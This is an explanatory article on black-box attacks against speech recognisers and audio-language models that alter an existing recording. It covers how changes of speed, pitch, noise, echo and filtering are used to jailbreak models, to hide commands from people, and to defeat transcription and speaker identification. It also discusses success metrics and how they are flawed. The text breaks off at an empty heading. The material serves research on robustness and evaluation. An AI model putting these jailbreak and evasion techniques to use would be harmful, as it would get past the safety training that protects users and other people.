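# Black-box attacks on speech and audio models that only alter an existing recording

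## What the attacker may change, and how speech models process a recording

Speech and audio models are machine-learning systems that take recorded sound as input. Speech recognisers turn the sound into text, speaker-identification systems match it to a person, and large audio-language models (language models with an added audio input) answer it in text or speech. All of them can fail when the recording changes, for example because of a bad phone line or a noisy kitchen. An attacker can cause such failures deliberately by taking an existing recording, changing its speed, pitch, loudness, echo or frequency content, or adding noise, and submitting the result. Each such change is called an edit. The attack is black-box if the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's weights, internal scores or gradients (the derivatives that show how each input value affects the output).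 The attacker also keeps the wording the same, unlike in the many attacks where the request is reworded until a model accepts it.

What an edit can achieve depends on how much of it survives the model's own processing of the sound.

### From sound to numbers

When someone says "please turn off the lights before you leave", a microphone converts the air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage thousands of times a second. Each measurement is called a sample. Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, works at 16,000 samples per second, so a three-second recording of the sentence becomes 48,000 numbers. That rate can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 hertz, so anything an attacker adds above that limit is lost before the model receives the sound.

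Radford, Kim and colleagues, in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe what Whisper does next. It cuts the samples into windows of 25 milliseconds and starts a new window every 10 milliseconds, so that neighbours overlap and the sentence yields about 300 of them. A Fourier transform computes how strong each frequency is within a window. A bank of 80 filters then pools these strengths into 80 bands, spaced along the mel scale, which approximates how people perceive pitch:

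m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f / 700), with f in hertz.

Going from 100 to 200 hertz covers about 133 mels, and going from 4,000 to 4,100 hertz only about 24. The bands are therefore narrow at the low end, where much of the energy of a voice lies, and wide at the top. The last operation is a logarithm, which compresses the range of loudness. In the notation of *Optimizing Multi-Stuttered Speech Classification* (2024), slightly simplified, the whole calculation is

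S(m, t) = log Σ X(f, t) · M(m, f),

where X(f, t) is the strength of frequency f in window t, M(m, f) is the weight that filter m gives to that frequency, and the sum runs over all frequencies. The result is a table of about 300 columns and 80 rows, the log-mel spectrogram.

The table holds less information than the recording. It keeps the strength of each frequency but drops the phase (how the component waves line up in time), and each filter merges many frequencies into one value. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that several different recordings can therefore produce the same or nearly the same features. An attacker can look for a recording that the machine still transcribes as a command but people can no longer understand.

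A neural network called the encoder turns the table into a sequence of embeddings, lists of numbers that each summarise a short stretch of sound in its context. Whisper's encoder halves the frame rate and produces one embedding for every 20 milliseconds, about 150 for the example sentence. A second network, the decoder, generates the transcript piece by piece from these embeddings. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, describes a pipeline from the previous generation of recognisers, in which the network assigns a probability to every character in every 20-millisecond frame. This gives raw strings such as "llo-ockk", which a search procedure turns into "lock". Speaker-identification systems use most of the same components but skip the decoding step and output a probability for each known speaker.

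In a large audio-language model, a language model replaces the decoder and receives the embeddings much as it receives text. Recent models compress the sound heavily at this point. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes an encoder that starts from Whisper's weights and produces 25 embeddings per second. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives a rate of 12.5 per second. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes an encoder that takes a finer spectrogram of 128 bands and shrinks it sixteenfold in time, to 6.25 embeddings per second, or one every 160 milliseconds. At these three rates, the sentence about the lights becomes 75, 38 and 19 embeddings. The properties of the sound that survive depend partly on what the encoder learned to keep. For Qwen3-Omni, 90% of the encoder's training data was speech recognition, where only the words matter, and 10% was general audio understanding.

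### Systems that transcribe first and systems that do not

Many voice products use a cascade, in which a recogniser transcribes the speech and a language model receives only the text. The first ChatGPT voice mode worked this way, with a third model to speak the answer. According to OpenAI's May 2024 announcement, *Hello GPT-4o*, the text model could not observe tone, multiple speakers or background noise. GPT-4o replaced the three models with one network that processes the audio directly. Both designs remain in use. In September 2026, Google released a live speech model and a separate transcriber together (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026, *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe*).

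An edit to a recording can change a cascade's answer only by changing the transcript, but it can also affect an end-to-end model through anything else the embeddings carry, such as pace, pitch or a background hum. Some current systems mix the two designs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a voice model that listens and speaks at the same time and passes harder questions to another model. In the developer version, that other model can be a text model such as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). An edited recording then affects the voice model directly, and the text model only through what the voice model passes to it.

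End-to-end models may make only limited use of the second route. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could name the emotion in a speaker's voice when the words were emotionally neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, was right 34.9% of the time from the audio alone, against 12.5% for uniform guessing. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared end-to-end models with cascades built on the same underlying language model. Ultravox v0.6, an open model, gave almost the same answers as its cascade when sorting news stories by topic (an agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and when both were wrong, they picked the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio differed much more from its cascade, with an agreement of 0.54 on judging sentiment.

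Billa also defines the "acoustic surplus" of a task as the information about the right answer that the audio carries beyond the transcript. Refusing a harmful request should involve almost no surplus, since the words normally determine the right answer. If an edit leaves the words intact but the model stops refusing, either the model misrecognized the words or something other than the words influenced its decision. Both happen, and few experiments separate them cleanly.

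Direct access to the sound can also be a weakness. In Billa's tests, background chatter as loud as the speech lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on sentiment by 10.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a cascade with Whisper as its first stage.

### The attack as a formula

Write x for the original recording, T for an edit and θ for its settings. The attacker sends

x′ = T(x; θ).

For a change of speed, θ is a single number. For added noise, it is a choice of noise and a loudness. If several edits are applied in sequence, θ lists the settings of each. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a test collection of edited harmful requests, uses an equivalent notation, Edit(a, e), for a recording a and an edit e.

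The formula needs an added condition, or silence would count as an attack on a speech recogniser. Usually, people must still understand the speech, meaning that a listener who hears x′ should write down the same words as one who hears x. Hidden commands reverse this condition, since the machine must still recognise the command in x′ while people nearby must not.

The formula also shows how little the attacker controls. An attacker who uses gradients can change every sample separately, and the example sentence has 48,000 of them. An edit has only a few settings, and they act on the whole recording at once. Edits therefore take little compute and are often robust, but they are poorly suited to steering a model towards one particular output.

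### How much the attacker knows

Published attacks differ widely in what they assume about the attacker. The assumptions form a ladder.

| What the attacker has | What guides the choice of settings | Inside the restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed edit and no feedback | Nothing from the target | Yes |
| Random edits and a success or failure signal | The visible answer to each try | Yes |
| Search guided by scores | A number for each try that shows how close it came | Only if the attacker computes the number from visible answers |
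| A surrogate model | Gradients of a different model, which the attacker can inspect | No |
| Full access | Gradients of the target itself | No |

Abdullah and colleagues call the most restricted position "no-box". Their example is a caller who wants to defeat the automatic transcription of tapped phone calls but never sees a transcript, and so cannot know whether the edit worked. A less restricted attacker can see the model's answers and try again. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) draws random settings for the edit, sends the edited request, has a separate classifier judge the answer, and repeats until an attempt works or the query budget (the number of inputs allowed per request) runs out. The budget for audio was 7,200. The classifier judges only text that any user would see, so the method needs no access to the model's internals.

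Guided search is a borderline case. If a recogniser returns probabilities with its answer, say 90% for "lock" and 7% for "look", an attacker can make a small change to the recording, see whether the 90% falls, and continue in the direction that lowers it. With enough queries, the attacker can estimate the gradients without seeing them. These probabilities are internal scores, so an attack that uses them falls outside the restriction. A search that grades only the visible answers and adjusts the settings accordingly stays within the limits on access, but it is already a form of optimisation, so its results should be grouped with those of the stronger attacks rather than those of random edits.

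A surrogate attack looks black-box from the target's side because the attacker may send it just one recording, but the attacker has already used gradients from another model to make that recording. Researchers disagree about whether such attacks transfer to the target. Abdullah and colleagues found that audio attacks built with gradients almost never transferred, even between two copies of a system trained separately with the same data, architecture and random seeds. Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported successful transfer from DeepSpeech, an open recogniser, to commercial systems such as Microsoft's, and blamed earlier failures on weak traces of the target phrase in the altered audio. Ordinary signal processing depends less on whether gradient-based attacks transfer, since it exploits feature extraction that many systems share. It also takes fewer queries and less time. In the 2020 survey's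 own table, a signal-processing attack takes about 10 queries and a few seconds, while Devil's Whisper, a hidden-command attack, takes 1,500 queries and 4.6 hours.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

Adding background noise to a recording and adding a gradient attack's perturbation are the same operation, x + n, where x is the recording and n is the added signal. They differ in where n comes from. Cheng and colleagues use crowd or machine noise from a sound library, which was made without reference to the target model, so adding it is an ordinary edit. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates a "signal transform", a standard audio operation, from an "adversarial signal", which someone has optimised against a model.

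The same reasoning applies to a fixed waveform. A universal perturbation is one added signal that works on many recordings. Using one requires only mixing two files, with no access to a model, but it still falls outside the restriction if the signal was trained. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) trained attack snippets against two small English versions of Whisper on one part of a collection of recorded talks and tested them on another part. Its baseline of random snippets falls inside the restriction, although the operation on the recording is the same.

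Voice conversion, which replaces the speaker's voice and keeps the words, is harder to classify. It alters an existing recording, so it fits x′ = T(x; θ), and it requires no access to the target. But T is now a neural network that generates a new voice, and its settings are no longer a few numbers with a plain physical meaning. Cheng and colleagues count celebrity accents and emotions as edits alongside speed and volume, using tools that range from a standard audio utility to speech synthesisers. Feng and colleagues put accent, emotion, age and gender in a separate "acoustic" layer. Their grouping is better for explaining results, because a change of accent alters how someone speaks the words, and if an attack then succeeds, signal processing alone can't explain the success.

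Synthesising the same words again in another emotion does not meet the definition of an edit attack, because there is no existing recording x to alter. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) start from written requests and have a commercial speech synthesiser read each one in six styles, including panicked, angry, fast and whispered, without changing the wording. They have strictly black-box access, submitting audio and receiving only answers, and use six queries per request. The study otherwise matches an edit attack, and it addresses the same question of whether delivery alone can change a refusal. However, each style changes several acoustic properties at once, and the commanding style needed a different voice, so Qian and Li also report results without that style.

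The source of the original recording doesn't matter. Cheng and colleagues generated theirs with text-to-speech, and Hughes and colleagues paid people to read the requests aloud, but both edited the recordings only after they were made.

### What counts as success

An attacker who wants a **wrong transcript** succeeds if the model outputs anything other than the correct one. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. It is a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. If the speaker says "do not open the back door" and the transcript reads "do open the back door", the error rate is one in six, or about 17%. The harmless variant "don't open the backdoor" has an error rate of four in six, or about 67%. Radford and colleagues standardise spelling and contractions before counting errors, which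 cut Whisper's measured error rate by as much as half on several datasets. A report of an attack should therefore also give the error rate on the unedited recording, counted in the same way.

**Speaker identity** covers two tasks: identification, which picks a speaker from a list, and verification, which accepts or rejects a claimed name. The attacker may want to avoid recognition, in which case any other name counts as success, or to pass as a particular person, which is harder. The success rate is the share of recordings on which the attacker achieves the chosen aim. Verification needs separate figures for false rejections, which lock out the rightful user, and false acceptances, which let in a stranger.

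A **hidden command** must be tested on both the machine and people. Researchers measure the share of commands that the device carries out. They also ask listeners what they heard, or compute the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the original with the power of the change. Chen, Zhang and colleagues warn that this ratio describes the size of a change and not how people perceive it. It can be badly misleading for edits. For example, speeding up a recording slightly shifts nearly every sample, so the ratio is very low even though listeners can still follow every word.

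**One chosen output** is the hardest aim, where the attacker picks a sentence in advance and must make the model produce it. This is easier when the target sounds like the original, so "lock" is easier to turn into "clock" than into "open". Most of the targeted attacks in the 2020 survey needed full knowledge of the model, which is consistent with an edit having only a few settings to adjust.

A **jailbreak** is an input that makes a model comply with a harmful request it was trained to refuse. Feng and colleagues define the attack success rate as

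(1/n) · Σ E(x′, M(x′)),

where M(x′) is the model's answer to an edited request, E is 1 if a judge finds that answer unsafe and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over n requests. Nearly everything depends on E. Cheng and colleagues require a harmful verdict from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and more than 50 words of answer. Qian and Li require two of three automatic judges to agree, plus more than 50 tokens (word pieces) of substance. Hughes and colleagues check flagged answers by hand and accept incomplete ones if they contain relevant information. They measured 71% for Best-of-N on GPT-4o's Realtime interface in 2024. Qian and Li, who reran the method with a budget of about 7,000 on GPT-4o's audio preview, measured 13.2% and attribute the gap to their stricter criteria. The two interfaces differ as well, so the criteria may not explain all of it.

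Whether a success rate is counted per attempt or per request matters as much as which judge scores the answers. If each edited version had an independent 5% chance of working, six tries would succeed on about 26% of requests and a hundred tries on more than 99%. Real attempts at one request are not independent, but more tries still raise the chance of success, so a success rate means little without the query budget. Models also differ in how often they give harmful answers to unedited audio. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, an older open model called BLSP did so for 47.5% of openly harmful questions, and GPT-4o-Audio for 0.7%.

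Evaluating a defence also requires the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model or its safeguards refuse, because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. The ten open models that Feng and colleagues tested refused 17.1% of harmless spoken requests even with no defence added.

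## The edits and what each does to the model's input

Published attacks use ordinary operations from audio software. Most studies use the same few operations and differ mainly in how strongly they apply each one. Best-of-N, by Hughes and colleagues, combines six edits over very wide ranges, while Jailbreak-AudioBench, by Cheng and colleagues, applies each edit at a few fixed settings. *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents AJailBench, a test set of spoken jailbreaks with a toolkit of seven edits. *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) concentrates on echo and reverberation.

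| Edit | Hughes and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Roh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About a third to three times normal | 0.5 or 1.5 times normal | Yes, within limits from a similarity test | – |
| Gaps and fades | – | – | Gaps of up to 0.1 seconds; fades at both ends | – |
| Pitch | Up to 20 semitones up or down | 4 or 8 semitones up or down; rising steps | Yes, within limits from a similarity test | – |
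| Filtering | – | – | – | Low-pass filter in a "whisper effect" |
| Loudness | A thousandth to a thousand times | 2, 5 or 10 times on one stretch | Whole clip | Lowered in the whisper effect |
| Added sound | Noise, music or speech | Crowd, machine or white noise | Rain, crying, horns or music; inaudible tones | Faint white noise in the whisper effect |
| Echo and rooms | – | – | – | One echo, three reverberations |

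The example below is again the three-second clip of "please turn off the lights before you leave", which has 48,000 samples and about 300 columns in its log-mel spectrogram.

### Speed, gaps and silence

There are two ways to speed up a recording. The simple one plays the samples faster, like a tape:

x′(t) = x(β · t),

where β is the speed factor. At β = 1.5 the clip shrinks to 32,000 samples, or two seconds, and its spectrogram to 200 columns. Every frequency also rises by half, so the voice sounds about seven semitones higher.

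Most toolkits instead change the duration and keep the pitch. Song and colleagues use a phase vocoder, which cuts the recording into short overlapping windows, puts them back closer together or further apart, and adjusts the phases so that neighbouring windows join smoothly. This also gives 200 columns, but the bands of energy stay at the same heights. The two methods are easy to confuse. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that reruns several audio attacks, gives the tape formula for the speed edit in Jailbreak-AudioBench but says in the same passage that the pitch does not change.

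At 1.5 times normal speed, Whisper's encoder produces about 100 embeddings for the sentence instead of 150. A "t" that lasted 60 milliseconds now lasts 40 and fills four columns instead of six. The speaker sounds hurried, but a listener can follow the words. At three times normal speed, the sentence takes one second, and many listeners will miss some of it. Slowing the clip to half speed doubles the number of columns to 600, and the phase vocoder often adds a slight metallic ring.

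Trimming silences a short stretch:

x′(t) = x(t) · I(t),

where I(t) is 0 inside the gap and 1 elsewhere. The longest gap that Song and colleagues allow, 0.1 seconds, covers 1,600 samples and leaves a dark vertical stripe about ten columns wide. The effect depends on where the gap falls. Between two words nobody notices it, but in the middle of "off" it can delete the "f".

A fade multiplies the start of the clip by a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1, and the end by a ramp that falls back to 0. With a half-second fade, the sound 50 milliseconds into the clip has a tenth of its normal amplitude, so an opening "please" starts almost inaudibly. Inserted silence adds empty columns to the spectrogram and delays everything after it. Between words, it sounds like hesitation.

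### Pitch and filtering

A shift of p semitones (twelfths of an octave) multiplies every frequency:

f′ = f · 2^(p/12).

Raising the pitch by four semitones multiplies the recording's frequencies by 1.26. Eight semitones multiply them by 1.59, and 20 semitones, the edge of the Best-of-N range, by 3.17. The duration stays the same.

Raising the pitch moves higher frequencies up by more bands in the spectrogram than lower ones. By the mel formula, the range up to 8,000 hertz spans about 2,840 mels, so neighbouring bands lie about 35 mels apart. A shift of four semitones moves a voice's basic pitch from 120 to 151 hertz, about one band higher, and moves a resonance from 2,000 to 2,520 hertz, nearly six bands higher. These resonances of the throat and mouth distinguish one vowel from another, so a simple pitch shift also alters the information that identifies the words. Any sound that started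 above about 6,350 hertz, including part of an "s", moves past the 8,000-hertz limit and is lost. To listeners, the speaker sounds like a smaller person, or like a cartoon character when the shift is extreme.

Jailbreak-AudioBench also has an "intonation" edit. Peng and colleagues describe it as splitting the clip into segments and raising the pitch of each one more than the one before, for example by 0, 2, 4 and 6 semitones. With the widest steps, the last segment ends up an octave above its original pitch. On the spectrogram, the pitch rises in steps instead of the smooth curve a person produces when asking a question.

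Filtering weakens some frequencies and leaves others. Roh and colleagues use a low-pass filter,

H(f) = 1 / (1 + (f / f_c)^(2n)),

where f_c is the cutoff frequency and n sets how steeply the response falls. Below the cutoff H is close to 1, at the cutoff it is one half, and above it the values fall quickly, so the top rows of the spectrogram go dark. The voice sounds as if it came through a wall.

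The filter is part of their whisper effect, which reduces the clip to 0.3 times its amplitude, filters it, and adds faint white noise to imitate breath. Unlike a real whisper, in which the vocal cords do not vibrate, the edited clip keeps the pitch of the original voice. The published code also scales the finished clip back up to full volume, so the only lasting effect of the first step is to make the noise about three times as strong relative to the voice.

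### Loudness

A change of volume multiplies every sample by the same number, x′(t) = k · x(t). The change in decibels is 20 · log₁₀(k), so doubling the amplitude adds about 6 decibels and multiplying it by ten adds 20. Because the spectrogram holds logarithms, the change adds the same amount to every cell and leaves the pattern unchanged.

This holds only for moderate volume changes. Large ones distort the wave because a 16-bit recording stores only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. When the volume is multiplied by ten, any sample beyond about 3,277 in either direction hits the limit, which flattens the peaks of the wave. This flattening, called clipping, adds frequencies that the speaker never produced. At a factor of 1,000, the top of the Best-of-N range, almost all audible speech clips and the sentence turns into a harsh buzz. At the bottom of the range, a peak of 20,000 shrinks to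 20, which leaves only 41 different values to describe the wave. The rounding errors become audible as hiss when someone turns the volume up again.

Emphasis applies the same formula to one stretch of the clip. Peng and colleagues amplify mainly the first verb ("turn" in the example). A tenfold increase in amplitude raises the columns under that word by 20 decibels and leaves the neighbouring columns unchanged. A person who stresses a word usually also raises the pitch and lengthens the vowel, so the edit sounds more like someone briefly turning up the volume.

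### Added sounds, echo and rooms

Added noise follows x′(t) = x(t) + γ · n(t), where n is the noise and γ its strength. Studies usually state the strength as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(speech power / noise power).

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, the noise has a tenth of the speech's power and about a third of its amplitude. At 0 decibels they have equal power, and at −10 the noise has ten times the speech's power. Best-of-N covers −10 to 30 decibels. Its appendix describes the noise as inaudible at −10 and dominant at 30, which is backwards under this definition.

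Noise changes quiet cells of the spectrogram far more than loud ones. If a vowel puts 60 decibels into one cell, a pause leaves 20 in another, and 50 decibels of noise is added to both, the vowel's cell rises to only 60.4 decibels while the pause's cell rises to 50. The contrast between them falls from 40 decibels to about 10. White noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies, does the most damage in the wide bands at the top of the spectrogram, where consonants such as "f" and "s" have much of their energy. Listeners usually lose these consonants before they lose the vowels.

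The effect of added noise also depends on its type. A horn completely covers a few words, while rain slightly obscures the whole request. Background speech is acoustically similar to the request, and a model can treat its words as the user's. Hughes and colleagues use one file each for noise, music and speech, so that only the loudness of each varies between attempts.

An echo adds one delayed, weaker copy of the clip:

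x′(t) = x(t) + α · x(t − d).

Roh and colleagues give typical values of 0.3 for α and 0.2 seconds for the delay d, although they give a different baseline for their follow-up tests. At these typical values, a copy of the whole spectrogram appears 20 columns to the right and about 10 decibels weaker, and the end of each word overlaps the start of the next. People know this echo from bad phone connections and usually understand the speech without trouble.

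Reverberation is what a room does to speech, with thousands of overlapping echoes from the walls. To copy a room, an engineer records how it answers a very short sound such as a clap. This recording is the impulse response h. The edit then combines it with the speech by convolution:

x′(t) = Σ h(τ) · x(t − τ), summed over all delays τ.

Each output sample is a sum of the current input sample and earlier ones, weighted by h. The simple echo is the case where h has only two spikes. One of the three responses that Roh and colleagues use imitates an ordinary room with a reverberation time of about 0.6 seconds, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. This is 9,600 samples, or about 60 columns of the spectrogram, where every bright patch trails off to the right. If the sound fades at a steady rate, a vowel is only 10 decibels weaker a tenth of a second after it stops, and can still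 be loud enough to hide a soft consonant. The other two responses come from a railway setting and from an electric guitar, whose resonances also strengthen some frequencies over others.

Song and colleagues' toolkit can also add a tone outside human hearing, A · sin(2πft), with f below 20 hertz or above 20,000 hertz. Listeners don't notice the tone, at least on equipment that plays it cleanly.

Edits interact when an attacker chains them. For example, if the attacker adds music before shifting the pitch, the shift changes the music as well. Hughes and colleagues tested only one order.

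### Compression and resampling

None of these toolkits includes compression or a change of sampling rate as an edit, although recordings often go through both before they reach a model. Resampling to the 8,000 samples per second of a traditional phone line removes everything above 4,000 hertz, which makes the sentence sound like a phone call. Converting the clip back to 16,000 does not restore those frequencies, so about 20 of the 80 bands stay nearly empty.

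Lossy formats such as MP3 discard components that people can't hear because louder ones nearby mask them, and store the rest less precisely. The spectrogram hardly changes at high quality, but at low quality it has holes, mostly in the upper bands, and people notice a watery sound. Compression can also partly undo an earlier edit, because these formats tend to discard very faint added sounds.

### What the model's own processing removes

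The tone above 20,000 hertz is the easiest edit to remove, because it is far above the 8,000-hertz limit and a correct resampler filters it out. If the resampler has no such filter, a tone at 21,000 hertz reappears at 5,000 hertz, where both people and the model can detect it. The tone below 20 hertz passes through the resampler, but it affects only the lowest few bands, where speech has little energy.

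Some edits change the waveform but not the spectrogram. Inverting the waveform, x′ = −x, changes every sample, and the "noise" this adds (x′ − x) has four times the power of the speech. The spectrogram is identical because the strength of each frequency does not depend on the sign. More generally, edits that alter only the phase tend to lose most of their effect in the spectrogram, while changes to speed, pitch and reverberation move energy between its cells and so reach the encoder.

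Normalisation determines whether a volume change reaches the model. Many older recognisers subtract each frequency band's average over the clip. This removes any constant gain and the effect of a mild filter, since both add a constant to each band. It cannot recover bands that a strong filter has emptied, nor does it remove emphasis on one word, which changes the differences within the clip. Whisper's public code does not subtract the averages. It raises any value more than 80 decibels below the loudest one to that floor, then rescales all values with fixed constants. Increasing a recording's amplitude tenfold without clipping therefore shifts the values by half a unit, on a scale where they can differ by at most two units. The encoder receives this shift, but training on recordings of many different volumes should have made it robust to such changes.

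Whisper pads every clip to 30 seconds with silence, so adding silence to the end of a short clip doesn't change the model's input, but adding it to the start moves the speech later.

Some models add a step that converts sound into discrete tokens, which can cancel out small edits. Peng and colleagues distinguish these from models that pass on continuous features. GLM-4-Voice, an open model that uses tokens, replaces each 80 milliseconds of speech with the best-fitting entry from a fixed list, so the example sentence becomes about 38 tokens. An edit changes the language model's input only if it makes a different entry the best fit, a threshold that models with continuous features don't have.

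Phones and calling apps commonly suppress steady noise, even out the volume and cut long silences before the audio reaches the model. This processing is most likely to remove white noise and volume changes, while a second voice is hard to separate from the first. An attacker who uploads a file to a developer interface may bypass it. Companies publish little about the processing in their closed models, so outsiders mostly infer it from test results.

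### Checking that the words survive

Song and colleagues turn the requirement that the request must survive the edit into a condition on the settings,

S(x, x′) ≥ τ,

where S measures how similar the meaning of the two clips is and τ is the lowest value they accept. Most of the other studies set no such limit. Hughes and colleagues state that their edits keep requests intelligible, but the outer ends of their ranges make that doubtful, especially when a clip combines triple speed with a large pitch shift and loud noise. Such combinations are rare, because the method draws its settings from a bell curve centred on moderate values.

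Their scoring indirectly checks whether the model understood the request, since a model that didn't is unlikely to answer with relevant information. This is arguably enough to measure the danger, because an attacker who gets a usable answer doesn't care whether a bystander could follow the recording. But it doesn't establish why the attack worked, since a single misrecognised word can also prevent a refusal.

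A second recogniser gives a more direct measure. Roh and colleagues transcribed their edited clips with Whisper-large-v3 and computed the word error rate, averaged here over six languages:

| Edit | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Whisper effect | 0.10 |
| Echo | 0.11 |
| Guitar reverberation | 0.26 |
| Room reverberation | 0.65 |
| Railway reverberation | 0.71 |

(The text of the same paper quotes much higher averages that do not match its tables.) The first two edits leave about nine words in ten correct. The railway response causes about seven errors for every ten words spoken, so a jailbreak rate measured on those clips partly reflects how models respond to garbled speech. Roh and colleagues find that edits with more transcription errors also produce more unsafe answers, and they interpret this as weaker safety in difficult acoustic conditions. It could equally mean that the models stop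 refusing because they no longer receive the requests intact. Reporting success separately for clips with low error rates would help distinguish the two explanations.

The choice of recogniser also matters because all five models in that study build on some version of Whisper. The error rate is therefore a reasonable guide to what these models can extract, but a poor guide to what people can understand. Average error rates can also mislead. The whisper effect gave a rate of 3.46 for English with a Kenyan accent, against 0.09 to 0.15 for the five other accents. A rate above 1 requires inserted words, and at 3.46 the recogniser must have added at least two words for every word spoken. A few transcripts with very many inserted words could cause this even if most of the clips were clear.

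Song and colleagues used human ratings to help set a threshold τ for transcript similarity. Three students rated 150 clips, which had gone through up to 15 rounds of random edits, from 0 (nothing intelligible) to 10 (completely clear). After 13 rounds, most clips scored below 4, a level at which listeners lose much of the speech. The researchers then applied 13 rounds to the whole test set, had Whisper transcribe each clip before and after the edits, and set τ to the average similarity between the two transcripts, 0.638.

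The threshold is too lenient because it is the average score of clips that had become hard to understand, so many such clips pass. The final test set is probably better than the threshold suggests, since the researchers stopped at 10 rounds and report checking every edited clip by hand. Their toolkit is the only one of these whose published validation has people rate the recordings. Any human reviewers in the other studies judge the models' answers.

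A lenient check on the recording misleads most when the definition of success is also lenient. Suppose 100 clips are so noisy that nobody can follow them, and a model replies to each by asking the user to repeat the question. A scorer that only looks for refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I can't" would give an attack success rate of 100%, while a judge that requires a harmful answer to the request would give 0%.

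The results for AJailBench show signs of this problem. Its attack success rate counts every answer without a refusal phrase, and the edits raised that rate for all five models tested. But for all five, the answers also became less relevant to the requests, and a smaller share of them violated policy. For the small GPT-4o audio model of December 2024, policy violations dropped from 35% to 25%. A separate harmfulness score rose slightly for four of the five models, so some of the added successes may be real, but many of the missing refusals probably occurred because the models no longer interpreted the question correctly.

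An easy way to check whether an edit harms comprehension is to apply it to harmless spoken questions. If a model still answers them correctly, poor comprehension is an unlikely explanation for its missing refusals. Roh and colleagues asked their models 100 commonsense questions per language, and the models answered 90% correctly in English and 58% to 66% in the other five languages. However, the researchers describe this as a test on clean audio, so it measures comprehension only before the edits.

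## Edits that make machines and people hear different things

Speech recognisers and human listeners rely on different parts of the same sound. An attacker can remove a part that only the recogniser relies on, so that it wrongly transcribes speech people can still follow. Distorting a part that only people rely on makes a command sound like noise to them, but the machine still carries it out. Researchers at the University of Florida demonstrated both attacks in 2019, without gradients and with at most 15 queries per recording.

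### Cutting the quiet components

Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, set out to help a dissident whose government transcribes phone calls automatically and searches the transcripts for keywords. The caller knows nothing about the government's recogniser, and the person at the other end must still understand the call. The title refers to one result, in which a recogniser transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville", the name of a town in Florida.

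The attack first splits the recording into components. In the simpler version these are pure tones, and a discrete Fourier transform gives the strength and phase of each one:

f_k = Σ x_n · e^(−2πikn/N), summed over all samples n,

where x_n is the nth sample, N is the number of samples, and f_k describes the tone that completes k cycles over the length of the clip. The example sentence ("please turn off the lights before you leave", 48,000 samples) splits into about 24,000 tones. This step loses nothing, since adding all the tones together restores the recording exactly.

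The attacker then picks a threshold, sets every weaker tone to zero, and adds the rest back together. A fairly small number of strong tones carry most of the energy in speech, so the result can sound much like the original even after removing thousands of weak ones.

The threshold must be high enough that the recogniser gets the words wrong, but low enough that people still understand them. To find it, the attacker sends an edited clip and reads the transcript, then removes more tones if the transcript is correct and fewer if it is wrong. Each query halves the remaining range. For 24,000 tones, 15 queries are enough to find the smallest cut that fools the recogniser, because 15 halvings can distinguish 32,768 possibilities. Abdullah and colleagues allowed at most 15 queries. This is a mild form of guided search, since it uses only transcripts and adjusts one number.

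A second version uses singular spectrum analysis, which derives the components from the recording instead of using fixed tones. Dropping the weakest components fooled the recognisers with less distortion.

The main test used the 1,000 most common English words, one per recording, and five speech recognisers of the time: two Google services (one for clean speech and one for phone calls), Facebook's Wit, Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, and CMU Sphinx, an older system that makes little use of neural networks. On all five, the attack eventually changed the transcripts of at least 85% of the words. The distortion was less than the GSM codec of older mobile networks causes on average, which the researchers took as the limit of what people can understand. Google's phone model was the most resistant, probably because Google had trained it on noisy calls. White noise was less effective, changing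 the transcripts of only 35 of 100 single-word recordings sent to Google, and it lowered the average quality score to 1.06 on a scale from 1 to 5.

An attacker can also edit only a small part of a sentence. In 240 recordings of full sentences, the researchers edited one speech sound at a time, averaging 31 milliseconds, and removed a fixed share of its components without any search. The errors often spread to the words that followed, because recognisers use earlier words to predict later ones. Wit transcribed "masquerade parties tax one's imagination" as "stop". The damage depended heavily on the system. On a measure of shared words, where 1 means identical transcripts, Wit averaged 0.36 and Google's clean-speech service 0.78. Vowels were the most vulnerable sounds. The researchers suspect that recognisers learn the regular resonances of vowels too exactly and fail when part of the pattern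 is missing.

The same edit worked on speaker identification. The researchers trained Microsoft's Azure service on 20 voices, with seven sentences from each speaker, and tested it on three further sentences in which they had edited a single speech sound. An attempt succeeded if the service named a different speaker than it did for the unedited sentence. Editing vowels again worked best, and the researchers estimate that editing one sound in every eight words gives a high chance of success. A caller can avoid being identified this way but cannot choose which speaker the service names instead.

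### Do people still understand the speech?

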